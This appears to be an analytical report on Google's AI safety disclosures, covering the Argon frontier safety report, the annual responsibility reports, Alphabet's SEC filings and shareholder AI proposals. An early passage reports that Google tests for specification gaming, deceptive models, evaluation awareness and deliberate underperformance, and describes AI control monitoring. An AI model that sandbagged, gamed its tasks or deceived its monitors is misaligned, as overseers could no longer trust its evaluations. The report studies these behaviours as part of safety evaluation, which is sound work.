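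The Argon report discusses loss of control from page 63 to past page 90, compared with about three pages of misalignment results for Gemini 3 Pro. Google compares the model with the CCLs and with the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness, then makes two broader assessments.

The first concerns AI research. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, and people remained involved where Argon was automating parts of the work. The other concerns loss of control itself and includes a section on the key assumptions, which critics can challenge without access to Google's internal data. Google also looked for cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but misses its purpose.

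The mitigations now include "AI control", which generally means measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims. Google's sections under this heading cover monitoring and prevention. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had relied on the model's lack of skill at deception. That argument weakens as models improve, so Google will increasingly need protections that work against a model that is good at deception.

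Google also gave evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance their own section within the CBRN assessment. The Gemini 3 Pro report had covered them mostly in an appendix. The move makes sense because a model that hid its knowledge of biology would directly undermine the finding on biological weapons.

### Fuller reports and less visible decisions

Google published its safety documents sooner and in more detail over the three releases. The first model's card came out 22 days after the model in 2025, while the two later models had cards at release. Google's frontier safety results grew from about nine pages of a model card to most of a report of more than 90 pages. The most useful addition is the testing of safeguards, because the earlier documents covered what the models could do in much more depth than how well Google could prevent misuse.

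Google cites its other rules unevenly. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card mentions the AI Principles and Google's content policies, while the Gemini 3 Pro framework report refers only to the company's "general responsibility and safety practices". Neither document names the Secure AI Framework or the Prohibited Use Policy, though Google listed security measures for Gemini 3 Pro. The Argon report has sections on account enforcement and trusted access, which bring the rules for users into the frontier assessment and better reflect how the safeguards work together.

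Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold by solving 4 of 12 hard tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11, was still between that threshold and the CCL. Google has not said what score would have put either model past the CCL. It leaves the decision to cybersecurity experts who review the results. Relying on expert judgement is reasonable when no single score captures the danger, but outsiders cannot tell whether the experts were being cautious or reaching a convenient conclusion without seeing their reasons.

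Google has also disclosed little about its 2025 response plan. It announced the plan after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold, and version 2.0 of the framework required a governance body to approve it. When Gemini 3 Pro passed the threshold, Google wrote only that it would continue to deploy mitigations. It did not report who had approved the plan, whether the work was finished or how much it had improved safety. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans", which is hard to reconcile with the Gemini 3 Pro report.

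Google has also not disclosed whether anyone objected to these releases, or whether its reviewers delayed any of them or attached conditions. The two-week restriction on Argon is the clearest sign that safety findings can affect a launch, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers demanded it or Google had planned it from the start to benefit defenders.

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google called its strongest model on 28 October 2026, will show whether the faster reporting lasts. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has an entry dated 5 November but none for Carbon. Google may consider Argon's documents sufficient for the whole Gemini 4 family, in line with its policy of one full report per family. If so, anyone who wants to know how Carbon scored will have to rely on results for Argon, the weaker model.

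## Google's annual responsibility reports

Google writes its safety reports on individual models, such as Argon, mainly for specialists. It also publishes a yearly report for a wider public on how it governs AI across the company. Google chooses what goes into it, and some editions include much more about its decisions than others.

### From the AI Principles updates to the progress reports

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) began the series. Google intended it to direct practitioners to technical work and give a general audience a sense of the "breadth of our activity", a much more modest aim than an audit. Google used similar titles for its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the 2021 and 2022 editions, and its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) introduced a new title, which Google used again in 2026.

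| Edition | Length | Main subjects | Example of something Google held back or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 20 pages | Training, tools, reviews, outreach | Text-to-speech code and models |
| 2020 | About 20 pages | Training, tools, reviews, outreach | Celebrity recognition, limited to vetted media companies |
| 2021 | About 20 pages | Governance, research, products, policy | Custom AI for judging creditworthiness |
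| 2022 | About 40 pages | Governance, research, products, policy | Imagen, an image generator |
| 2023 | More than 40 pages | Governance, research, products, policy | Automatic video dubbing, limited to authorised partners |
| February 2025 | 17 pages | Governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | No refusals, but some phased launches |
| February 2026 | 16 pages | Governance, case studies, benefits, partnerships | No specific case |

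The older editions are the most informative about hard decisions. In the 2021 edition, Google explained why it would not build custom AI to assess people's creditworthiness. A Google Cloud committee concluded in 2019, and confirmed in 2020, that such a product, built with the technology and data of the time, could disadvantage people by race or gender. A second committee, whose four senior members all had to agree, then turned down many individual customer projects. Google Cloud later paused all custom work of this kind until it could reduce the risks.

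Readers can also follow one decision, and Google's reasons for it, across several editions. In 2022, Google wrote that it would not release Imagen to the public without more safeguards. Its tests had found a bias towards lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes about jobs. Google had at first blocked all images of people, even in internal tests, then allowed them without photorealistic faces after testing a face filter on 20,000 synthetic images. A year later, Google described weighing the risk of deepfakes against the value of image generation to small businesses. It decided to make the technology available with filters and strict testing.

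The 2025 report had a new title, and Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, signed the foreword. Most of the responsible innovation team had moved to trust and safety a year earlier. Google also reorganized the report around the four functions of a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which makes the account of its standard process clearer. For example, the report includes the requirement that an application that generates video have a way to identify its output as AI-generated.

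The 2025 and 2026 reports do not give the number of reviews Google conducted, which had more than doubled in 2023, or describe any project that Google refused. Refusals are some of the best evidence that a review process has real power. Without them, readers cannot tell whether every project was sound, teams dropped the bad ones early, or reviewers rarely stopped anything.

### The 2026 report

The 2026 report contains many checkable facts, though checking some of them would require access to Google's records. It also contains many assurances that Google does not quantify.

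| Subject | Checkable fact | Unquantified assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 | "World-class human experts" provide critical oversight |
| Model testing | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 had Google's "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" |
| Governance | The Launch Review forum approves model releases | Launches meet "rigorous responsibility standards" |
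| Security | Google opened a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in 2025 | Gemini 3 is "our most secure model yet" |
| Robotics | Google published a method for writing robots' rules of behaviour in March 2025 | Safety work helped make its robotics models "best in class" |
| Users under 18 | None | "Heightened protocols and mitigations" |

The count of 350 exercises is the only figure Google gives for the amount or results of its safety work. In the previous edition, Google reported more than 150 exercises by the same team but didn't give the period they covered, so readers can't work out how quickly the testing grew.

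Google gives many more numbers for the benefits of AI. It reports nearly a million screenings for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and flood warnings that helped more than 3,250 Nigerian households protect themselves. Google writes in the foreword that it forecasts floods for 700 million people, but later describes coverage of floods that affect more than 2 billion. The two numbers may measure different things, but Google doesn't explain the difference.

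Without the cover, foreword and conclusion, the report has 13 pages. Seven are mainly about governance and safety, four are mainly about benefits, and two cover both. Splitting the mixed pages equally gives a rough estimate of 62% of pages for governance and safety and 38% for benefits. The governance pages have more text, so their share would probably be higher by word count. In the 2025 edition, no page was mainly about benefits.

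Google defends the mixture on principle. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) write that responsibility is also about "enabling broad access" to AI. This is reasonable, since withholding a good medical tool can harm patients, but a successful eye test is not evidence that Gemini's safeguards work.

The eye screening page is nevertheless one of the best accounts of responsible deployment in the report. Google first checked the model against past cases, then ran a large study of patients in India and Thailand. It obtained the CE marking that European rules require for medical devices, and its local partners got clearance from regulators. Google describes no similar series of outside approvals for Gemini.

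AI Magazine (2026) called the report "a detailed account", while Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini: Google's reassuring operational approach*, thought Google's main aim was to reassure users and policymakers. Both descriptions fit, because Google gives plenty of detail about its processes and little about what they achieved.

### What a testable report would contain

Outsiders would need six kinds of information to test a company's claims about safety:

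- **Scope:** the models, products and months that the report covers.
- **Method:** who ran each test, on which version, with what access, and what counted as a failure.
- **Results:** figures that include the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.
- **Failures:** what went wrong, how serious it was and whether the company fixed it.
- **Decisions to delay or refuse:** how many there were, with reasons for the important ones.
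- **Changes since the previous year:** new commitments, and also any that the company weakened or dropped.

Some of this takes very little space. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises outside tests of an Anthropic model in a few lines for each evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, received an early version on 22 September 2025, tested it for dangers such as self-preservation, and checked its findings by changing key features of the test environment. METR's *Safety Security Framework Diff* (2025) outlines a developer's safety framework with separate headings for independent evaluators, the contents of model reports and updates to those reports.

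The table scores Google's two latest reports on these criteria. A report gets 0 if it has nothing specific, 1 if it has a specific example, and 2 if it has enough for an outsider to check the main claims.

| Criterion | 2025 | 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 | 1 | Both name some models and products, but neither lists the launches covered |
| Method | 1 | 1 | 2025 names public benchmarks for the open model Gemma; 2026 describes the defences of Chrome's AI agent |
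| Results | 1 | 1 | 2025 lists certificates and an outside rating; 2026 mentions three improvements in Gemini 3 without figures |
| Failures | 0 | 0 | Neither describes a specific failure |
| Decisions to delay or refuse | 1 | 0 | 2025 describes phased launches; 2026 has only a general policy of phasing |
| Changes since the previous year | 1 | 1 | Both mention new or updated rules, but neither lists dropped commitments |
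| **Total out of 12** | **5** | **4** | |

The scores involve judgement, and a one-point difference means little. The results row shows why neither report gets full marks even where it is specific. Google wrote in 2025 that Gemma's results were "within acceptable thresholds", but did not give the thresholds. It also reported that an outside assessor had rated Google Cloud's AI "mature", but that rating covered the division's readiness to meet governance standards, not the safety of a particular model.

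Both reports describe policy changes poorly because Google leaves out the unwelcome ones. The 2025 edition mentions the updated AI Principles but not the bans that Google had just removed. The 2026 edition describes the new threshold for harmful manipulation but does not mention that the same revision of the Frontier Safety Framework dropped the requirement that a governance body approve response plans.

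The older editions would score higher on the criteria where the recent ones score lowest. The 2021 edition would earn two points for its account of the creditworthiness decision, and the 2022 edition would earn at least one for describing Imagen's biases.

### Whether outside scrutiny "validates" Google's practices

In the 2026 report, Google writes that scrutiny by outside evaluators "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in its updated framework, which was then version 3.0. Most of the framework's practices, such as the safety case reviews that Google DeepMind (2025) describes, are steps that Google takes, so a model cannot adhere to them. The sentence makes more sense if Google means that it followed these practices when developing and releasing its models.

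Google DeepMind says in its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro that it asked specialist groups to evaluate the model's safety and find areas for improvement. The groups chose their own methods and used structured tests, open-ended probing and red teaming.

In an exercise on chemical and biological weapons, testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save trained people time, but that it gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes made them worse off. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

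These results support Google's conclusion that the model was below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for such weapons. They are valuable because the independent testers could have contradicted Google. But a tester who sends prompts to a model can't see when Google finished its own assessment or who approved the release, so the outside results could agree with Google's even if Google had skipped a required review.

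The outside testers evaluated the model, and Google itself considered whether their tests had revealed deficiencies in its risk process. It "noted that they confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". The testers had also used an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable, which is a sensible but internal check.

It is also hard to ask the evaluators about the claim, because Google did not name most of them in the framework report. The newsletter thezvi criticised this omission. In the progress report, Google names three groups that assessed Gemini 3 but does not say what each one found. It also says it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, but does not report the institute's conclusions.

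The evidence would support a narrower statement, such as "outside tests agreed with our findings on the model's capabilities". To justify "validates", Google would need an audit of its conduct that compared the framework's commitments with dated test records, security checks and release decisions. If the audit found that Google had kept 27 of 30 commitments, readers would want to know about the other three. Version 3.0 does not require such an audit, and Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties only "where required or appropriate".

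### The case for a general report

A short general report is still useful. Few people will read more than 90 pages on Argon, but a teacher or a legislator's assistant could read 16 pages and learn which rules exist and where to find the details. The 2026 report links to Google's policies, its research papers and the framework report on Gemini 3. Adding every test result would make the report much harder to read, and some details could help attackers.

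This arrangement works only if Google publishes the technical detail elsewhere, which it does not always do. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complains that Google only briefly summarized its frontier safety tests for that model, without detailing the results.

Other information belongs in the annual report because it concerns the whole company rather than one model. This includes how many launches Google reviewed in a year, how many it changed or refused, and which commitments it dropped. Publishing every refusal might reveal product plans or discourage teams from asking for advice, but Google could give totals and describe a few cases in general terms, as it did for creditworthiness in 2021. This would take one more page, and the report would still be shorter than any of the first five editions.

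## AI risk in Alphabet's filings and investor communications

Alphabet's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, contain much less about severe AI risk than the safety reports that Google publishes voluntarily. Alphabet has less freedom in these filings than Google has in its responsibility reports, because the law sets out what a company must cover and investors can sue over misleading statements.

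### Risk factors and materiality

A risk factor is a company's written warning about something that could make its shares a risky investment. SEC rules require companies to describe material risk factors in the annual Form 10-K and report material changes to them in the quarterly Form 10-Q.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of losing half the company can therefore matter more than the certain loss of one small office.

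The test measures importance to investors, which can differ greatly from importance to everyone else. Suppose a model contributed to an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, and courts made Alphabet pay $20 billion. Shareholders would bear 2% of the direct loss, plus any losses if customers left or governments restricted the company. A risk that is severe under the Frontier Safety Framework could therefore look modest in a 10-K.

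Companies rarely estimate the probability of these risks. The rules do not require an estimate, and plaintiffs could attack a published figure if the company's staff had privately estimated a higher one. Broad warnings are safer because the company can later argue that it told investors about the danger. A 1995 law also protects many forecasts from lawsuits if "meaningful" warnings accompany them, which encourages companies to write long lists of things that "may" or "could" go wrong.

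### AI in the annual report

Alphabet first listed AI among its risk factors in its 10-K for 2018, filed in February 2019. It warned in one sentence that products using AI "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". Google had published its AI Principles in the summer of 2018.

Alphabet's 10-K for 2025 still includes a version of that sentence but omits the "can" and states that products that use AI "raise ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges". By its 10-K for 2024, Alphabet had also given AI its own risk factor.

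Alphabet filed its 10-K for 2025 on 4 February 2026. In an AI risk factor of about 200 words, the company lists issues including harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. It says that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise, and that unintended uses of its tools may harm human rights, privacy or employment.

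AI appears in many other risk factors, mostly as a commercial matter. Alphabet warns that AI is reshaping advertising, that rivals may build better models, that chips and electricity are scarce, and that competitors are trying to hire its AI staff. torre.news' *Alphabet calls out new AI-related risks* (2026) likewise described the added AI risks as business risks, including a possible effect on advertising. The whole risk section took up about 15 pages in Alphabet's 10-K for 2024 and about 14 in the next one.

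The table shows how the business, risk and cybersecurity sections of Alphabet's 10-K for 2025 treat the main subjects of Google's frontier safety work.

| Subject | Mentioned? | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Framework | No | "Guided by our AI principles", in the business section |
| Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and alert thresholds | No | None |
| Catastrophic misuse | No | "Increased potential for misuse and abuse", in a passage on problematic content |
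| Loss of control or misalignment | No | The admission that Alphabet may not find every AI problem in time |
| Theft of model weights | Not by name | Theft of intellectual property, and "data exfiltration" by states |
| Laws on frontier AI | Yes | California's and New York's 2025 acts |

These sections mention terrorism as a threat to Alphabet's own computer systems, not as something a model might assist. Alphabet also tells investors that laws in the two states impose safety and reporting obligations on developers of frontier models. It treats those obligations as a possible cost and does not describe the harms that the laws are meant to prevent.

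Alphabet also states that the information on its websites is not part of the 10-K, so the safety reports Google publishes online are not statements in that filing.

### Gemini's thresholds and the filings of the same months

In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Less than three months later, Alphabet described Gemini 3 in its 10-K as "our most intelligent AI model yet", but did not mention the alert in the filing's business, risk or cybersecurity sections.

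Alphabet changed only one risk factor in its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) of 29 April, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed the cyber alert threshold and Google had published version 3.1 of the framework 12 days earlier. That risk factor concerns investment in new products and infrastructure, and Alphabet added a clause to it about liabilities from "new regulatory requirements".

Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, dated 22 July, added or revised warnings about investment, financing, privacy law, share sales and dividends. It did not change the AI risk factor, so the February text still applied.

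The omission is easy to defend for alert thresholds. They are only early warnings, and a reasonable investor might not care that a model had crossed one.

The Argon findings are harder to dismiss because Google reportedly could not rule out that the model had reached its biological and cyber Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google published the safety report on 13 October 2026, about two weeks before Alphabet's third-quarter results. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) opens its account of the quarterly filing with advertising figures and $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031.

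### The board and its new risk committee

The most direct statement about AI oversight is in board chair John Hennessy's letter at the front of Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Hennessy writes that the board is "actively engaged with management" in overseeing a "multi-layered approach for responsible AI development", but he does not name the layers in the letter.

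In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee made up entirely of independent directors. Hennessy presents it as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and links it to the "unique issues" of emerging technology and generative AI.

The committee exists because of a shareholder lawsuit, though concern about AI may have influenced its remit. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to settle the suit, which blamed its directors for the company's antitrust troubles. As part of the settlement, Alphabet promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance.

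The Audit Committee had traditionally overseen Alphabet's main risks. The board now divides the work:

| Committee | Main risks it oversees |
|---|---|
| Audit Committee | Financial matters, and operations and infrastructure, especially reliability, business continuity and capacity |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and compliance with laws |

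Alphabet does not name AI safety as a responsibility of either committee in this summary. The Risk and Compliance Committee would most likely handle a dangerous model, since one could cause legal, reputational and operational problems at once. Some directors may also hear about one through the AGI Futures Council, which includes board members.

Cybersecurity incidents have a much clearer route to the board. Alphabet says in its 10-K that its staff log security incidents and promptly escalate any that could be material. Senior managers decide whether an incident is material, with advice from outside lawyers where appropriate, and discuss material incidents with the Risk and Compliance Committee. SEC rules generally require the company to disclose an incident within four business days of judging it material.

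This process would cover the theft of Gemini's weights, which would be a security incident, but not a test showing that Gemini had reached the cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL), because no breach would have occurred. The Frontier Safety Framework also does not require anyone to tell Alphabet's board about a model that reaches this level or to consider whether investors should know.

### What executives told investors in 2026

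At the start of Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Jim Friedland, the head of investor relations, referred listeners to the risk factors in the 10-K and 10-Q. Companies routinely open calls this way to limit their legal liability for forecasts. An investor looking there for information on severe AI risk would find the 200 words in the AI risk factor.

Pichai's April letter in the annual report to shareholders gives a similar impression of management's priorities. He wrote that Alphabet remained "laser-focused" on advancing its models in intelligence, personalisation and agents (Alphabet, 2026). Safety could be part of all three, but he didn't list it as a separate priority.

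Growth and spending were the main topics of the July call. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, opened with "exciting momentum" and reported that revenue had grown 24% in a year and cloud revenue 82%. The company also sharply raised its planned capital spending and acknowledged pressure on short-term profits, according to Eastmoney's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026), a Chinese report on the call. The shares fell more than 3% after hours.

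Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, or 121% of its cash from operations, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. To meet its plan for the year, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter.

Pichai defended the spending by telling investors that AI was driving growth in searches and that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Love and Alba (2026), in *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*, reported that the shares still fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Despite that headline, revenue had risen 25% and only net income had fallen, according to Xinhua's figures.

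Investors can follow Alphabet's spending on data centres and chips to within $100 million. On safety spending, Alphabet says in the AI risk factor only that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its products, which would be true at almost any level of spending. The infrastructure spending affects safety because a company that must earn a return on such large investments has a stronger reason to release a model quickly, and a delay on safety grounds costs it more.

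### Why Alphabet might leave severe risk out

Alphabet could argue that severe AI risk is immaterial, but the argument depends on a probability that nobody can estimate with much confidence. If, for example, a Gemini-assisted catastrophe had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the company $500 billion, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, which is tiny beside Alphabet's revenue. If the chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $5 billion a year, and a reasonable investor would probably want to know about the risk.

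It is also hard to see why the 10-K leaves out a model's possible contribution to a biological attack, given the other risks it includes. Alphabet warns investors that people might use the word "Google" so loosely that the company loses its trademark, and that earthquakes could damage its data centres.

Read literally, the general language in Alphabet's AI risk factor already covers severe risk. A terrorist's use of Gemini would be an unintended use, and the risk factor mentions "claims, lawsuits" and regulatory scrutiny as possible results. But the same sentence also covers minor harms, such as a chatbot insulting a customer. The SEC discourages risk factors so generic that they could apply to any company, and much of this one could appear in the 10-K of a bank that uses a chatbot.

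The other explanation is that disclosure is legally risky. A specific warning could help victims of an attack show that Alphabet had foreseen it. If Alphabet described a threshold in a filing, it would also have to consider each quarter whether the description was still accurate before its chief executive and chief financial officer certified the report.

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* strengthened this explanation. The court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule, because the omission must have made a statement misleading. A company that says nothing about a subject may therefore be safer under that rule than one that discloses only part of it.

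Fear of lawsuits explains at most part of why Alphabet keeps the details in safety reports. Google already publishes the awkward facts, including the Gemini 3 Pro results, so a victim's lawyer could find them even if the 10-K omits them. Publication also lets Alphabet argue in its defence that the market already knew. A specific warning in the 10-K could also protect the company if the risk came true.

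Omitting a material AI risk from its filings may have become legally riskier for Alphabet in June 2026, when it set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion of new shares on the market. Companies normally incorporate their 10-K and 10-Q filings into the documents for such sales. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a registered offering can sue if the company left out material facts it had to disclose, without proving that it meant to deceive them. However, they must trace their shares to the offering, which is often difficult.

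### When a reassuring statement could mislead

Rule 10b-5 covers official filings, and it can also cover a press release, a blog post or a model card if investors would reasonably rely on it. Investors who sue under the rule must generally show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

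A company's public claims about safety can lead to securities charges. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing issued a press release saying the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem and had begun to redesign it. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them.

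Courts are more forgiving of vague optimism than of specific claims, and opinions fall in between. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to hear. The table applies these distinctions to four statements by Alphabet and Google. No public information suggests that any of them was fraudulent.

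| Statement | Kind | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet aims to build "the most advanced, safe, and responsible AI" (10-K for 2025) | Aspiration | Very little, because it is so vague |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro is "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm" (model card, 2025) | Opinion | Google did not believe it, or left out test results that seriously undercut it |
| Cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed" (Gemini 3 Pro report, 2025) | Judgement that implies test results | Google's own tests showed that the mitigations usually failed |
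| Outside scrutiny "validates" that Google's models adhere to its safety practices (progress report, 2026) | Claim about evidence | The evaluators had not examined those practices |

The last statement is the most open to a legal challenge, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the difference between testing models and auditing Google's conduct mattered to investors and affected the share price, which would be hard.

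Shareholders have sued Alphabet over what it left out of its quarterly filings. In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data to outside developers, but it did not tell the public until October. In the meantime, Alphabet told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court held that shareholders had plausibly argued that these statements were misleading, because Alphabet had presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true. The court rejected claims over several vaguer statements. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

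The same court ruled similarly against Facebook in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

Suppose Google learns in May that criminals have used Larch, the invented cyber model, to shut down ten hospitals, and keeps this secret. In July, Alphabet leaves its AI risk factor unchanged, so investors still read that unintended uses "may" lead to lawsuits. That would closely resemble the Google+ case. If Google had learned only that Larch had reached the cyber CCL, and no attack had occurred, shareholders would have a much weaker claim, because the risk would have grown but not come true. Their claim would be stronger if Google had publicly stated that Larch was safely below the threshold after its own testers had found otherwise.

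## Shareholder proposals and the founders' votes

Investors who want Alphabet to disclose more than its filings contain can put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Shareholders voted on AI proposals in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and rejected every one. Alphabet's founders control most of the votes. Their opposition defeated a proposal to change the voting system, but the AI proposals would probably have failed even without the founders' opposition.

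### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires a company to print a shareholder's proposal of up to 500 words in its proxy statement if the shareholder has owned at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. The company may exclude a proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns the company's ordinary business or that the company has already substantially implemented it.

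Most shareholder proposals are advisory. They are worded as requests because the law of Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated, gives directors the power to run the company. The board can decline a request even if a majority of votes supports it.

Companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff first whether the staff would object. Two changes in 2025 made exclusion easier. In February, Staff Legal Bulletin 14M shifted the focus from a policy issue's importance to society to its importance to the particular company. In November, the staff said they would stop giving their views on most exclusions for the season ending 30 September 2026. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the proponent, but they could rely mainly on their own judgement, and a shareholder who disagreed might have to go to court.

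Alphabet nevertheless printed ten shareholder proposals in 2026, down from twelve the year before. The small drop is weak evidence about the new policy, because shareholders also withdraw proposals after talks with a company.

### AI proposals from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 and 2025 results below come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025). The 2026 results come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis based on the company's official count. Support means votes in favour as a share of all votes for, against and abstaining, because Alphabet treats an abstention as a vote against. The board opposed every proposal.

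| Year and number | Lead proponent | Request | Board's main reply | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no. 11 | Trillium | Make the Audit and Compliance Committee responsible for AI and the AI Principles | The committee's charter already covers AI risk | 7.39% |
| 2024, no. 12 | Arjuna Capital | Yearly report on misinformation from generative AI | Existing policies and tools address it | 17.57% |
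| 2024, no. 13 | SHARE | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | Opposed | 18.51% |
| 2025, no. 10 | A shareholder | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | Opposed | 0.46% |
| 2025, no. 11 | National Legal and Policy Center | Yearly report on the use of data in AI | Opposed | 12.31% |
| 2025, no. 12 | AkademikerPension and SHARE | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | Opposed | 14.25% |
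| 2026, no. 6 | Inspire Investing | Report on water use and AI development | Environmental reports already cover it | 1.50% |
| 2026, no. 11 | Zevin Asset Management | Report on gaps in the oversight of customer and user data | Privacy and security controls are sufficient | 6.01% |
| 2026, no. 12 | SHARE | Write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter | The full board already oversees AI | 3.73% |
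| 2026, no. 13 | Vancity | Outside assessment of ways to reduce AI-generated falsehoods | Existing policies, tests and disclosures are sufficient | 9.26% |
| 2026, no. 14 | National Legal and Policy Center | Yearly report on the use of data in AI | Data controls provide comprehensive oversight | 12.21% |

At the 2025 meeting, a shareholder also presented a proposal on preloaded AI apps in Android. It was not in the proxy statement, and it received 342 votes out of 12.5 billion.

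Support for a report on misinformation and support for formal board oversight of AI both fell by almost half between 2024 and 2026, though the proponents and wording changed, so the comparisons are not exact. Support for the report on data barely changed. In 2025 Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended supporting the data proposal and opposing the one on religious and political bias. The data proposal won 27 times as many votes as the bias proposal.

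### The June 2026 meeting

**Proposal 12: AI in the Audit Committee's charter.** SHARE, a Canadian organisation that works with institutional investors, filed this proposal on behalf of the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. SHARE wanted the committee to formally oversee both AI risks to human rights and the implementation of Alphabet's AI policies, and to discuss significant matters with the full board.

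The main complaint in SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) was that nobody outside the company could tell which directors were responsible. The Audit Committee's charter had mentioned civil and human rights since 2020, but Alphabet deleted the reference when it reorganised its committees in October 2025. SHARE also asked whether the board had even known that Google had removed the bans from its AI Principles. It pointed out that Microsoft, Meta and Accenture had all written some form of AI oversight into a committee's charter.

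Alphabet replied that the full board discusses AI "regularly and extensively" and that the new Risk and Compliance Committee handles AI risks "as needed". It argued that broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible" as risks change, and that the directors' technical knowledge made a specific mandate unnecessary.

The board had made a similar case two years earlier in its reply to Trillium. Alphabet (2024) described AI as already "subsumed" within the Audit Committee's charter, and added that leaving a subject out of the charter did not show how much time directors spent on it. That is true, but investors can also use a charter to see whom to question when something goes wrong. Deleting human rights from the charter widened that gap, since the board could no longer point to the old wording.

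SHARE's choice of committee was a weakness. Since the reorganisation, the Risk and Compliance Committee had been the more natural group to oversee AI risks, so an investor who wanted formal AI oversight could reasonably have thought SHARE was asking the wrong directors to provide it. However, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reports that the new committee met only once in 2025, while the Audit Committee met 13 times.

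**Proposal 11: customer and user data.** Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, wanted a report on how weak oversight could let customers use Google's services for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) cites Google's military contracts, the use of Google Cloud in US immigration enforcement, and its expansion in Saudi Arabia.

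Zevin asked whether Google keeps enough control, through its contracts and monitoring, to enforce its own rules on such customers. It objected that Alphabet does not disclose what makes a contract risky enough to go to the board. It argued that investors have no objective way to tell which contracts Google would refuse now that the bans on weapons and surveillance are gone from the AI Principles. It also listed financial risks, including Iranian threats against Alphabet's assets in the Middle East and a verdict of about $426 million over the unlawful collection of user data.

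The board responded by listing many protections, including the Secure AI Framework, privacy reviews during product development, outside certification of Google Cloud, and reports on government requests for data. Most of these keep data from people who should not have it. They are much less useful when a customer has lawful access to the data and uses it to choose targets, which was Zevin's concern. The board also mentioned a risk council that oversees Google Cloud's data policies and product launches, but did not say whether the council can turn down a government contract.

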